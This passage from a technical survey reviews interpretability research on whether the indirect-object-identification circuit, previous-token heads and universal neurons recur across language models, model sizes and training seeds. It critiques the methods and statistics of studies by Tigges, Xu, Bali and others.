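Two circuits can have different connections and still compute the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simpler task, copying a sequence. After "A B C D … A B C", the model has to produce "D". They varied only how common the tokens were in the training text, using four frequency bands and a control sample. For each of these five conditions, they ran an automatic search three times in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits. The search goes through the model's connections and deletes those whose removal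 barely changes the output.

Circuits for different bands had different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger, but these differences were weak evidence of specialization. Connections found only in one band's circuit also helped on the other bands. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also left the computation intact. Even repeated searches within one band returned different connections that worked equally well. When several connections can do the same job, small differences in the data can determine which of them the search deletes first.

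A test that finds no difference may be too weak to detect one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on an artificial task in which one cue called for copying from the prompt and another for recalling a memorized answer. The same tests detected the difference in six of these models, where ablations had already confirmed that the two rules used different components. On the copying task, the transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The circuits did not distinguish token positions or individual features, so the models could still be specialized at those levels. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

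The choice between ablating heads and ablating connections mattered here too. Keeping all the outgoing connections of each sending component in the circuit, rather than only the selected ones, raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. In the IOI circuit, by contrast, ablating connections had given higher scores than ablating heads. There is apparently no standard correction for comparing studies of heads with studies of connections.

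The copying study varied only the frequency of the tokens, while Rai and colleagues changed the structure of the sentence or the number of items to keep track of, so the many failed transfers they found need not conflict with the copying results. The studies agree where they overlap, because all nine pairs of repeated-sequence variants transferred both ways. IOI variants failed to transfer so often that at least some of them probably use different mechanisms. Differences in their circuits' connections alone would not have shown this.

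### A baseline for comparing models

Suppose one group finds an IOI circuit in model A using active sentences about two people, and another group finds a different one in model B using passive sentences about three. Even if neither circuit explains the other model, this would be weak evidence that the models solve the task differently, since no pair of IOI variants transferred both ways even within GPT-2 small. A difference between two models' circuits means little unless it is larger than the difference between circuits found with different prompts in one model.

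To measure that baseline, researchers would have to use the same prompts, ablation and search method in both models. They would then have to repeat the search within each model on new samples and on reworded prompts. Comparing what the circuits do on each set of prompts is more informative than counting the parts they share.

The size of the baseline also depends on the level of detail. Connections vary a lot within one model, even between repeated searches. Heads seem more stable, at least in GPT-2 small, where all 26 remained in the circuit when both names occurred twice. The evidence for that stability comes from only two closely related changes to the prompt, and the 26 include several backup heads that barely passed the minimality test. Still, the choice of prompts could explain different connections between the same classes of head much more easily than it could explain another model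 solving IOI without any S-inhibition heads.

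## Tests of the indirect-object-identification circuit in other language models

Researchers looking for the IOI circuit in other models have mostly compared classes of head, such as name movers, rather than individual connections, which vary even within GPT-2 small. They asked whether each model detects the repeated name, steers attention away from it and copies the other name, and whether it does this with the same kinds of head. The models range from GPT-2 medium, which is essentially a larger GPT-2 small, to Mamba, which has no attention heads.

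### GPT-2 medium

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) repeats the IOI analysis in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. The researchers chose this model because they wanted to compare IOI with a second task that GPT-2 small did badly. GPT-2 medium preferred the right name on all 1,000 prompts. Like the original team, they used path patching and worked backwards from the output. They found every class of head from the original circuit in the larger model.

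Corresponding heads sit at broadly similar relative depths in GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 small. Head 18.5, an important name mover for IOI, is three-quarters of the way through GPT-2 medium, and the name movers in GPT-2 small are in layers 9 and 10 of 12. S-inhibition head 12.3 is halfway through GPT-2 medium, slightly earlier in relative depth than the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 small.

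The negative heads behave differently in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. On the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the negative name movers in GPT-2 small attend mostly to "Mary", the right answer, and lower its logit. Merullo and colleagues found only one active negative head in GPT-2 medium, head 19.1, which attends to the second "John" and lowers the logit of "John". In path patching, this head contributed more than any other to the logit difference.

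GPT-2 medium therefore uses the repetition in two ways. S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from "John", as in GPT-2 small, and head 19.1 also directly suppresses "John". Checking only which classes of head were present would not have revealed the second mechanism.

OpenAI trained both models with much the same recipe, so this was about the easiest test the circuit could have faced.

### Pythia at different sizes and stages of training

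*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) examines circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The researchers chose the Pythia family because its makers released 154 checkpoints of each model, covering 300 billion tokens of training. The smallest model never learned indirect object identification (IOI), so their comparison of IOI circuits starts at 160 million parameters.

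Tracing a circuit by hand at every checkpoint would have taken far too long, so they scored the connections automatically. For each prompt, they used a corrupted version with the opposite answer, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". If z is a component's output on the normal prompt and z′ its output on the corrupted one, the score for its connection to a later component is

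score ≈ (z′ − z) · g

where g is the gradient, which measures how quickly the loss changes as the later component's input changes. A gradient taken at one point can mislead. For example, if a head already puts nearly all its attention on one word, a small change in its input makes almost no difference, though a large one might. The method therefore averages g over several steps between the corrupted prompt and the normal one. It needs the same number of runs however many connections the model has, but its scores are only estimates of what corrupting each connection would do.

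Tigges and colleagues then kept the connections with the largest scores, positive or negative, and set all the others to their values from the corrupted prompt. They searched for the smallest circuit that retained at least 80% of the full model's performance, among circuits with up to 5% of the model's connections. They used 70 prompts from the original team's generator because larger sets did not give significantly better results and 70 fitted easily into memory.

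A circuit can pass this test while missing a fifth of the model's performance. The 80% isn't comparable with the original circuit's 87%, because these corrupted prompts favour the wrong name, whereas the original team's three-name prompts favoured neither. Seventy prompts is also a small sample, given how much faithfulness varied between prompts in GPT-2 small. But besides finding circuits automatically, the researchers tested the heads for known behaviours, such as copying the name they attend to, and used path patching to check that these heads affected the answer.

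In the Pythia models, name-mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, as the models improved on IOI or just before. Copy-suppression heads appeared over a similar period, though their speed and strength varied. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned IOI fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned about as slowly as the one with 160 million. Since all Pythia models train on the same data, the similar timing may come partly from the text rather than from a general property of transformers.

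Individual heads changed roles during training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover at about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. The model's main successor head, 5.9, lost that behaviour late in training, as head 11.0 gained more of it. The model's performance stayed steady through these changes. Tigges and colleagues thought self-repair, the kind of compensation seen in GPT-2 small's backup name movers, might be involved, but left the question open.

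To see whether the algorithm changed along with the heads, they measured each of its steps. They ablated a class of head, let the change act only through the next step, and calculated

share = effect of ablating the class / effect of ablating everything that could act on the next step

Name movers and copy-suppression heads had a share above 70% at the final step. The earlier classes were generally above 50%. In every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the shares stayed fairly stable once the circuit had formed.

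This is good evidence for an algorithm whose parts are interchangeable, because the shares could have fallen sharply when a major name mover dropped out. But the criteria for the classes were loose, since a head only had to score above 10% on the test for its class and lower the logit difference when ablated. When a class's share is only a little over half, other components contribute much of that step, possibly by a different method.

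Copy-suppression heads also help in Pythia, whereas they hurt in GPT-2 small. Tigges and colleagues explain that the model already strongly predicts both names by the time these heads act, and the heads lower the prediction for the one that has occurred more often. They don't depend on S-inhibition heads to do this. Head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium has much the same effect, so GPT-2 small may be unusual here.

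The models also differed in smaller ways. Unlike the larger models, Pythia-160M had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit. Larger models also tended to have circuits with more components, with a correlation of 0.72 for IOI. The researchers note that they studied only one model family, so they can't tell whether any of this holds for models with a different architecture or training recipe.

### A model trained only on Chinese

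A Chinese-only model shares essentially no training text with GPT-2, which makes it a more independent test. In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-2 small with CPM-distilled, a Chinese model with the same architecture and number of parameters. They translated the 15 IOI templates and the names into Chinese and had native speakers check them. GPT-2 ranked the right name above the wrong one on 99.5% of prompts. CPM did so on 84.5%, and the right name was its top prediction on only 57.5%.

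Path patching showed largely the same classes of head in both models, connected in largely the same way, except again at the end of the circuit. GPT-2 had negative name movers, while CPM had a copy-suppression head that read from the duplicate-token heads directly, rather than through the S-inhibition heads, and lowered the logit of the repeated name.

This difference may be smaller than the two labels suggest, because McDougall and colleagues had shown that a negative name mover in GPT-2 small is a copy-suppression head. The models may therefore contain the same kind of head but give it different inputs, so that it suppresses "Mary" in one and "John" in the other. The copy-suppression heads in both Pythia and CPM bypass S-inhibition and help the model give the right answer.

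Zhang and colleagues also examined BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model that answered 100% of the English prompts and 95% of the Chinese ones correctly. For 50 prompts in each language, they recorded how often each head made a substantial contribution to the residual stream. Across heads, these frequencies had a correlation of 0.72 between English and Chinese, compared with 0.48 between English IOI and an English past-tense task. Some of the shared heads may be useful for almost any task, which would explain why even the unrelated task correlated with IOI. The Chinese prompts were also translations that kept the structure of the English ones, which probably increased the agreement between the languages. Path patching and tests of individual heads also indicated that most heads play the same role in both languages.

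### Mamba and newer transformers

Mamba is harder to compare because it has no attention heads that could look back at a name. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification Circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) partly reverse-engineered how a Mamba model does the task. They found that layer 39 was a bottleneck for information about names. A convolution in that layer shifts each name forward by one position before the model stores it in its running state. This resembles the delayed storage that other researchers found in Mamba's version of induction.

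The researchers also adapted a method for automatically scoring connections so that it works on Mamba, and used it to find a circuit. Their results show that circuit methods can work on a model without attention heads. The results are weaker evidence that Mamba uses the same algorithm as GPT-2, because any similarity between the two circuits can only be functional and the account of Mamba's mechanism is incomplete.

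Recently, Rai and colleagues studied Llama and Qwen, and Franco and colleagues studied Gemma. Both groups compared IOI prompts within each model, and neither showed whether S-inhibition heads steer name-mover heads in these newer transformers.

### Different leading heads in Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE

The comparisons of transformers so far found mostly familiar classes of head. In a 2026 preprint, Xu used a different test on Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE, and concluded that the mechanism itself differs between models. The 500 IOI prompts all followed one template, with half in each order of the names, and used only words that are single tokens in all three models.

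Xu chose name movers and S-inhibition heads by their attention from the last word. Name movers had to attend more to the right name than to the repeated one, and S-inhibition heads had to attend more to the repeated name. Xu took the top five of each, along with all heads that passed separate tests for attending to the previous token or for induction. Xu then replaced the output of each whole group with its average and measured how often the right name was still the model's top prediction.

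The table shows the baseline accuracy and the change in percentage points after each removal. For the two groups of five, Xu also removed ten random sets of five other heads from the same layers, and the table gives the average change and its standard deviation.

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
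| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Five name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Random heads from the same layers | +2.7 ± 4.0 | −9.6 ± 8.8 | −0.5 ± 5.1 |
| Five S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Random heads from the same layers | −4.4 ± 7.3 | −6.6 ± 9.3 | −10.6 ± 13.5 |

The largest drop came from previous-token heads in Pythia, S-inhibition heads in OLMo and name movers in OLMoE. Xu concludes that the three models implement the task differently and that researchers should work out the circuit separately for each model.

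The random controls support some of these results better than others. Xu reports that removing name movers in OLMoE had 34 times the effect of removing random heads, but the ratio is that large mainly because the random average was close to zero. The drop was about 3.4 standard deviations beyond that average, which is still substantial. For S-inhibition heads, it was about 3.9 standard deviations beyond the random average in Pythia and 2.7 in OLMo. For name movers in OLMo it was less than one, so removing random heads could easily have had the same effect. An earlier comparison with a single random draw had made the S-inhibition result in OLMo look "infinite", because removing those random heads raised accuracy.

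The comparison with ten random draws does not include the largest drop, 82 points in Pythia, which came from removing eight previous-token heads in layers 1 to 7. In another experiment, on ordered series, Xu removed random heads from much the same part of Pythia. Removing five heads changed accuracy by anywhere from +1 to −73 points. Some of the previous-token group's effect on IOI could therefore come from losing that many early heads, regardless of what they do.

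### Whether GPT-2 small can do the task

Xu also states that GPT-2 small fails at IOI, ranking the correct name above the repeated one on only 57% of prompts, which is close to chance. The original team measured 99.3%, and Zhang and colleagues measured 99.5%.

Xu's prompts are printed with a space at the end. These models usually treat a space as part of the following word, so a stray one can disrupt the prediction. But it probably doesn't explain the result. For two of the other tasks, Xu gives token counts or positions that rule out an extra space. On these IOI prompts, the three larger models also ranked the right name above the other at least 99.6% of the time.

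Xu more likely tested a different model. In the companion paper on induction heads, Xu lists "GPT-2 124M", which has GPT-2 small's architecture but was trained on a web-text collection called FineWeb-10B and isn't the model that OpenAI released. Xu doesn't name the checkpoint in the IOI paper, so this explanation is an inference. If training used only about the ten billion tokens suggested by the collection's name, it may have ended soon after the stage at which name movers appear in Pythia.

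Either way, Xu's result doesn't show that IOI requires a billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-2 small can do it, and so can Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M.

### What the ablations can distinguish

Xu's table ranks groups of heads by how much damage their removal does. That ranking can differ between two models with the same algorithm, because breaking any one of several successive steps can spoil the answer, and the damage depends on how many backup heads each step has. Xu cites GPT-2 small as a model in which name movers matter most, but an ablation like Xu's might well have ranked them low there, since backup heads take over when the name movers are removed.

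Previous-token heads are also part of the original circuit, where they feed the induction heads. A large drop after removing them from Pythia would therefore fit GPT-2's algorithm if Pythia had few other ways to detect the repetition. But removing the induction heads lowered Pythia's score by only one point, so the previous-token heads must also matter for some other reason, which may or may not be specific to IOI.

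The labels are another problem, because Xu assigned them by attention alone. A head that attends to "Mary" could raise that name's logit, like a name mover, or lower it, like a negative name mover. Removing a mix of both kinds could have little effect or even help, as removing the "name movers" did in Pythia. Tigges and colleagues, who also tested what heads write, found that name movers contributed to the answer in Pythia models both smaller and larger than the one Xu tested.

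A head that attends from the last word to the repeated name, "John", could make the name movers attend less to "John", as S-inhibition heads do in GPT-2 small, or it could suppress "John" directly. Xu describes the OLMo heads as reducing the repeated name's logit, which sounds more like copy suppression. If that is what they do, OLMo's leading heads resemble head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium and the copy-suppression heads in Pythia and CPM. Path patching could settle this by showing whether the OLMo heads' effect passes through the queries of later heads.

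How important the heads appear also depends on the score. OLMoE's top prediction was the right name only 58.6% of the time, mostly because it sometimes wasn't a name at all. Top-prediction accuracy therefore depends both on whether the model predicts a name and on which name it predicts. Removing OLMoE's S-inhibition heads left accuracy almost unchanged but cut the average logit difference between the two names, which is what the original circuit explains, from 3.95 to 0.95. Xu's ten random draws cover only accuracy, so it's unclear how much of the fall in logit difference is specific to the S-inhibition heads.

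On this reading, the three models have more in common than one would think from their leading groups. In each model, removing heads that attend to the repeated name clearly weakened the preference for the right name or lowered the accuracy of the answer. In Pythia, removing these heads together with the name movers lowered accuracy to 37.6% and moved the logit difference from 4.00 to −0.47, so the model favoured "John". Xu interprets this as a late pathway that works alongside an early one. It is also roughly what one would expect if the late heads use information from the early ones.

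### Successor sequences and two other tasks

Xu ran the same kind of test on three more tasks. The successor task used 118 series, such as five consecutive days, months, ordinals or numbers. In the greater-than task, a model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In the variable-binding task, the prompt gives two people's cities and then asks for one of them. The table shows the leading group for each task and how removing it changed accuracy.

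| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | previous-token, −82 | S-inhibition, −32 | name movers, −18 |
| Greater-than | heads attending to the first year, −69 | no group above 1 point | previous-token, −6 |
| Successor | heads attending to the last item, −38 | heads attending to the last item, −81 | previous-token, −58 |
| Variable binding | five heads chosen after a correction, −16 | previous-token, −32 | previous-token, −38 |

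The greater-than task in Pythia gave the clearest result. Removing the five selected heads reduced accuracy by 69 points, while removing random sets of heads had no measurable effect. In OLMo, the same procedure hardly changed accuracy but reduced the gap between the scores for valid and invalid years by about 2. A study that recorded only the top prediction would again have missed most of the effect.

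The successor results are much weaker. Removing random heads from the same layers lowered performance by an average of 21 points in Pythia and 57.5 in OLMo, with standard deviations of 29.5 and 18.1. Removing the selected heads did more damage than removing the average random set, but some random sets could do as much damage by chance. In OLMo, all five selected heads were in the first layer, where the model does basic processing of its input, so removing almost any heads there does harm.

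These heads probably weren't successor heads in the sense of Gould and colleagues, because Xu selected them by attention rather than by the weight test. That test feeds the head the output of the first MLP layer, but the OLMo heads act before that layer. Xu's top candidate in Pythia, head 3.5, gave 91% of its attention to the previous token and only 7% to the last item. In the companion paper, Xu identifies the same head as Pythia 1B's strongest previous-token head. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether successor heads recur in these models.

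In variable binding, attention patterns can be a misleading guide to which heads a model needs. The five heads that Xu first selected in Pythia attended to the right city, but removing them raised accuracy from 49% to 86.4%. Four of the five attended mainly to the first token of the prompt, as many heads do in these models. Xu then excluded such heads and chose five others, and removing those five lowered accuracy by 16 points. The same exclusion failed in OLMo, where it ruled out heads that the model needed.

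Xu claims that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model share the same leading group at a comparable effect size. But previous-token heads lead for variable binding in both OLMo and OLMoE, with drops of 32.0 and 37.6 points, so the claim holds only if the cutoff for "comparable" is strict enough to separate these two. Xu also suggests that mixture-of-experts models generally rely on previous-token heads for such tasks, because these heads lead on three of OLMoE's four tasks. However, OLMoE is the only mixture-of-experts model in the study, and the lead for greater-than is small, at 6.0 points compared with 4.6 for the task-specific heads.

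### One algorithm or several

The studies disagree partly because they tested different things. This table shows which of Trott's axes each transformer study used to compare models.

| Study | Functional | Developmental | Positional | Relational | Configurational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merullo and colleagues | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Tigges and colleagues | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
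| Zhang and colleagues | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Xu | partly | no | no | no | no |

All four studies report the layers of at least some heads, but none systematically compares their positions. Corresponding heads are at similar depths in the two GPT-2 models, but this isn't true of every model. Head 4.6, a name mover in Pythia-160M for part of its training, is in a much earlier layer than any name mover in GPT-2 small, although both models have 12 layers.

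One interpretation is that language models share an algorithm and use whichever heads are available for each step. In support of this, the three studies that traced connections found the same sequence of steps in models that differ in size, training data and language. In Pythia, the sequence stayed the same even when individual heads changed function. If this interpretation is right, Xu's leading groups differ because each model has spare heads at different steps.

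Alternatively, the models may reach the same answers by different mechanisms. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained small models on a symbolic version of IOI and found that one layer with two heads was enough for perfect accuracy. Heads in the same layer can't use each other's output, so this model can't have a chain in which S-inhibition heads steer name movers. A symbolic task is much simpler than English text, but the result shows that IOI can be solved without GPT-2's sequence of steps. The recurrence of the chain in language models is therefore more informative, since the task doesn't require it.

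A shared algorithm explains more of the evidence from GPT-2, Pythia and CPM, as long as its last step can vary. All these models detect the repeated name and use S-inhibition heads to steer name movers away from it. GPT-2 medium, Pythia and CPM also have heads that directly lower the repeated name's logit, whereas the corresponding heads in GPT-2 small mostly lower the correct name's logit. Whether the models use one mechanism or two depends on how finely one describes their computations, as with Sun and Toneva's sorting procedures.

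Xu's results do not settle how OLMo and OLMoE identify the indirect object. The models could use the same algorithm as GPT-2 small, rely mainly on direct suppression, or do something different. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by patching the output of the heads that attend to the repeated name along one path at a time. If the effect passes mainly through the queries of later name movers, the models work like GPT-2 small. If it goes straight to the logits, they rely on direct suppression, and a search for GPT-2 small's S-inhibition heads would have found the right heads but mislabeled them.

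## Retraining the same model from different random seeds

GPT-2, Pythia and OLMo differ in architecture, training text and recipe, so when their circuits differ, researchers can't tell which of these differences is the cause. Retraining one model from several random seeds removes most of that uncertainty, because the architecture, data and settings stay the same and any difference between the resulting models comes from chance.

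When only the random seed changes, a component's failure to recur is more informative than its recurrence. If a component varies between two runs of the same training recipe, there is little reason to expect it to be more consistent across laboratories. A component that appears in every run may be a product of that recipe, and another recipe might not produce it.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia family, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes. The runs differ in both starting weights and data order. The study compared the models' performance, their internal representations and how their weights developed, and found training largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. These measures are broad, so two runs could match on them while relying on different attention heads.

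### Matching attention patterns in 1,210 models

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared individual heads. They trained 26 versions of a GPT-style transformer. Twenty-four had 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, MLP layers or none, and either Adam or AdamW as the optimizer (the procedure that updates the weights). They trained each of these 24 from 50 seeds on 2 billion tokens. The other two had GPT-2 small's architecture, one with each optimizer, and the researchers trained each from five seeds on 9 billion tokens.

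They then ran the models on 100 prompts. For each prompt, they turned a head's attention pattern, a table of the attention from every position to itself and every earlier one, into one long list of numbers. They compared two heads by the cosine similarity of their lists, which is 0 for patterns with no overlap. Write s(h, h′) for this similarity averaged over the prompts. They picked one seed model as the anchor and defined the stability of each of its heads h as

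S(h) = (1/(N − 1)) · Σₙ maxⱼ s(h, hₙⱼ)

where N is the number of seed models, n runs over the models other than the anchor, and hₙⱼ is head j in the same layer of model n. The formula finds the best match for h in each of the other models and averages those best similarities. Because it searches the whole layer, the arbitrary order of heads within a layer doesn't matter.

For example, suppose a layer has two heads and there are three seed models. The heads are A and B in the anchor, C and D in the second model, and E and F in the third.

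| | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

A's best matches are C (0.95) and F (0.85), so its stability is 0.90. B's are also C (0.70) and F (0.50), so its stability is 0.60, and the layer averages 0.75. The formula allows both anchor heads to match C and F, leaving D and E unmatched, so a fairly high average doesn't guarantee that every head has a distinct match.

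In the version with 8 layers, 8 heads per layer and MLP layers, average stability was 1.0 in layer 1, fell to about 0.70 in layer 5, and rose again in the last layers. The same dip appeared in other deep versions. In those with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was roughly 40 to 80% of the way through, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper versions. When Bali and colleagues allowed each head to be matched with a head in any layer, the scores rose only slightly. Most heads' best matches were still at a similar depth, although heads in the middle layers often matched one in a neighbouring layer.

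### How high unrelated heads would score

It is hard to judge whether 0.70 is high or low, because Bali and colleagues don't report a chance baseline, such as the scores of heads in untrained models. A simple calculation shows why one matters. Compare a perfect previous-token head with a head that spreads its attention evenly over all the positions available to it. On a prompt of n tokens, their cosine similarity is

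√((1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / n)

Bali and colleagues found that stability dropped sharply as they lengthened the prompts from 5 to 50 words, which they attribute to more varied interactions between tokens. Some of the drop probably comes from the similarity score itself, since even unrelated heads score higher on short prompts. Two heads that have nothing in common except that neither can attend to later tokens can score 0.68 on 5 tokens and 0.30 on 50.

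Many heads put most of their attention on the first token, which also inflates similarity scores. If one head gives 80% to the first token and 20% to the previous one, and another gives 80% to the first token and 20% to the current one, their similarity on a long prompt is about 0.94, so the score barely reflects the difference between them. Taking the best of 8 or 16 candidates raises all the scores further.

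The study's closest thing to a baseline compares heads within a single model. Heads in the early and late layers resembled the other heads in their layer, while those in the middle layers were the most distinct. In the layers with the highest stability, almost any head would therefore match fairly well. The fall from 1.0 to 0.70 reflects both real variation between runs and greater variety within each run. Subtracting a head's similarity to the other heads in its layer from its similarity to its match would give some idea of how much of the fall comes from variation between runs.

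The scores also measure only where heads attend, so a head that copies a token could match one that suppresses it. Bali and colleagues warn that circuits reported from a single model "risk being stochastic artifacts". Their results justify checking a circuit in more than one seed, but the researchers did not look for any particular circuit in these models, so they can't tell how often one fails to reappear.

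### The optimizer and the residual stream

Adam and AdamW differ mainly in how they keep weights small. At every update, AdamW also shrinks each weight directly by a small fraction:

w ← w − η · (Adam's step) − ηλw

where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the shrinkage. With AdamW, heads were clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLP layers and in all the attention-only models. Gains were small in the 2- and 4-layer models with MLP layers. The models' ability to predict text barely changed, so a setting that a developer might choose without much thought can affect how similar two runs are inside.

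Bali and colleagues tried AdamW because layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. In the 8-layer versions, the correlation between query weight size and stability ranged from −0.03 to −0.84. They report correlations of exactly 1 or −1 for the 2-layer versions, but these are uninformative because two points always lie on a line. They also confirmed that AdamW reduced the size of the heads' outputs.

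It remains unclear whether AdamW makes heads do more similar things. A head's attention scores grow with its query weights, and larger scores concentrate its attention on fewer tokens. Two heads that focus sharply on different tokens have a similarity near 0, while two diffuse heads overlap a great deal even if their functions differ. Smaller weights could therefore raise the stability score just by spreading attention over more tokens. Ablating the matched heads in both sets of models would help distinguish these explanations.

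The residual stream varied less between seeds than the heads that write to it, across architectures and with both optimizers. Bali and colleagues measured this with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which tabulates how similar a model's activations are for every pair of inputs, then measures how well two models' tables agree. CKA ignores rotations of the residual stream, which is necessary because the stream's coordinates are arbitrary. The heads were compared using cosine similarity, and a CKA of 0.9 and a cosine similarity of 0.7 are not on a common scale, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret. The finding is still plausible, since models trained to predict the same text have to end up with similar information before the output.

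Bali and colleagues also ablated each head in the anchor model and measured how much worse the model then predicted text. Within each layer, they correlated this damage with the heads' stability. The correlations became more negative in later layers, which they take to mean that unstable heads matter more there. They acknowledge that the correlations were small and somewhat noisy, which is to be expected with only 8 to 16 heads per layer. These results weakly support their further suggestion that the most important heads may be the hardest to find again in another run.

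### Previous-token heads in 36 Pythia models

Choosing a head with a known behaviour avoids some of these difficulties, because researchers can score each model separately instead of matching heads between models. Trott did this for previous-token heads in nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. He ran each model on ten English stories at 16 checkpoints and gave every head the score

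R = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ A(i, i − 1), summed over i from 2 to n

where n is the number of tokens in a sentence and A(i, i − 1) is the share of attention from token i to the one before it. A perfect previous-token head scores 1. For each model and checkpoint, he recorded the highest score of any head.

In all 36 models, this score started to rise at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models, using only the training step, accounted for 95% of the variation. The average correlation between trajectories was 0.99 for two seeds of the same model size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. Curves that all start low, rise and level off will always correlate highly, so the shared timing of the rise is more informative. Only four checkpoints came after step 1,000, which limits how precisely the later part of the rise can be dated.

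The agreement in timing is better evidence here than in Anthropic's 34 models, where a particular stretch of text could have triggered the induction heads. The extra Pythia runs shuffled the data differently, so a particular stretch of text is unlikely to explain the timing of previous-token heads. The timing could still depend on the training data, which was the same in every run, or on the settings, which were similar.

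Size had a small but regular effect. Larger models started to develop the heads slightly earlier, developed them faster and reached higher scores.

The layer in which these heads formed was much less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest previous-token heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and in layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, attention to the previous token showed some sign of peaking in the middle layers and was lower on average in later layers. A search restricted to one layer, like the main version of Bali and colleagues' score, would count a previous-token head as unstable even if it had only moved to the next layer.

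Trott deliberately chose a simple head and closely related models. He reasons that if even these had shown no regularity, researchers would have had little hope of generalizing about more complicated circuits. Like Bali and colleagues, he measured only attention, so neither study could have detected the differences between seeds that Singh and colleagues found in what heads output.

### Neurons shared between GPT-2 seeds

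Neurons in MLP layers recur much less reliably. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) used 100 million tokens of text to compute the correlation between every pair of neurons across GPT-2 models trained from five different seeds. Only 1 to 5% of the neurons were universal, meaning they had counterparts in the other models that consistently activated on the same inputs.

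This is far below the first-layer match rate that Li and colleagues found in vision networks, though the two studies used different matching rules. Unmatched neurons can still carry the same information in combination, so the result doesn't mean that 95% of what the models learned was different.

The universal neurons usually had clear interpretations, and Gurnee and colleagues sorted them into a small number of families. They also studied the weights and found that these neurons play several roles in simple circuits. Some deactivate attention heads. Others change the entropy of the model's prediction, which is how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. A third kind raises or lowers the probability of a whole set of tokens.

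They had expected universal neurons to be easier to interpret. If that holds generally, the literature is biased, because researchers tend to publish detailed accounts of neurons they can understand, and those may be the ones most likely to recur. Often finding well-known neurons again would then be weak evidence of how much of the rest of the model recurs.

A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), traced these neurons through training in five GPT-2 models. They appeared early and increased in number during training, especially in deeper layers. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at later ones. This persistence was not guaranteed, since heads in Pythia sometimes change roles late in training. Ablating the universal neurons significantly raised the loss, and those in the first layer had a disproportionate effect on predictions.

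### The smallest set of heads that carries the answer

None of these comparisons shows whether models trained from different seeds use the same parts to do a particular task. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this for indirect object identification (IOI). They used OpenAI's GPT-2 small and five models of the same architecture that Stanford's Mistral project trained with the same recipe but different seeds.

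The researchers used pairs of prompts that differ only in the repeated name. For example, a base prompt ending with "John gave a drink to" has the answer "Mary", and its donor prompt ends with "Mary gave a drink to" and has the answer "John". In the base run, they replaced the outputs of a chosen set of heads at the last word with the outputs of the same heads in the donor run. The patch succeeded if the model then gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary".

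Write μ(S) for the share of prompt pairs on which patching the set S succeeds. The size of the circuit at a threshold τ is then

M(τ) = the number of heads in the smallest set S with μ(S) > τ

For each model, He and colleagues took the 14 heads with the largest individual effects and tested all 16,384 subsets of them on 2,048 prompt pairs. To check whether they had missed a smaller circuit, they also tested each of the model's 144 heads alone and all 10,296 pairs. All six models preferred the right name on at least 98.9% of prompts. The table gives the success rate of the best set of each size, with layers and heads numbered from zero.

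| Model | Best head | Best pair | Best three | Heads needed at 0.9 | Heads needed at 0.95 | Smallest set at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Seed 21 | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 | 8.4, 10.10 |
| Seed 49 | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 | 8.0, 10.7 |
| Seed 81 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 | 8.7, 10.5 |
| Seed 343 | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 | 8.6, 10.0 |
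| Seed 777 | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 | 8.7, 9.0 |

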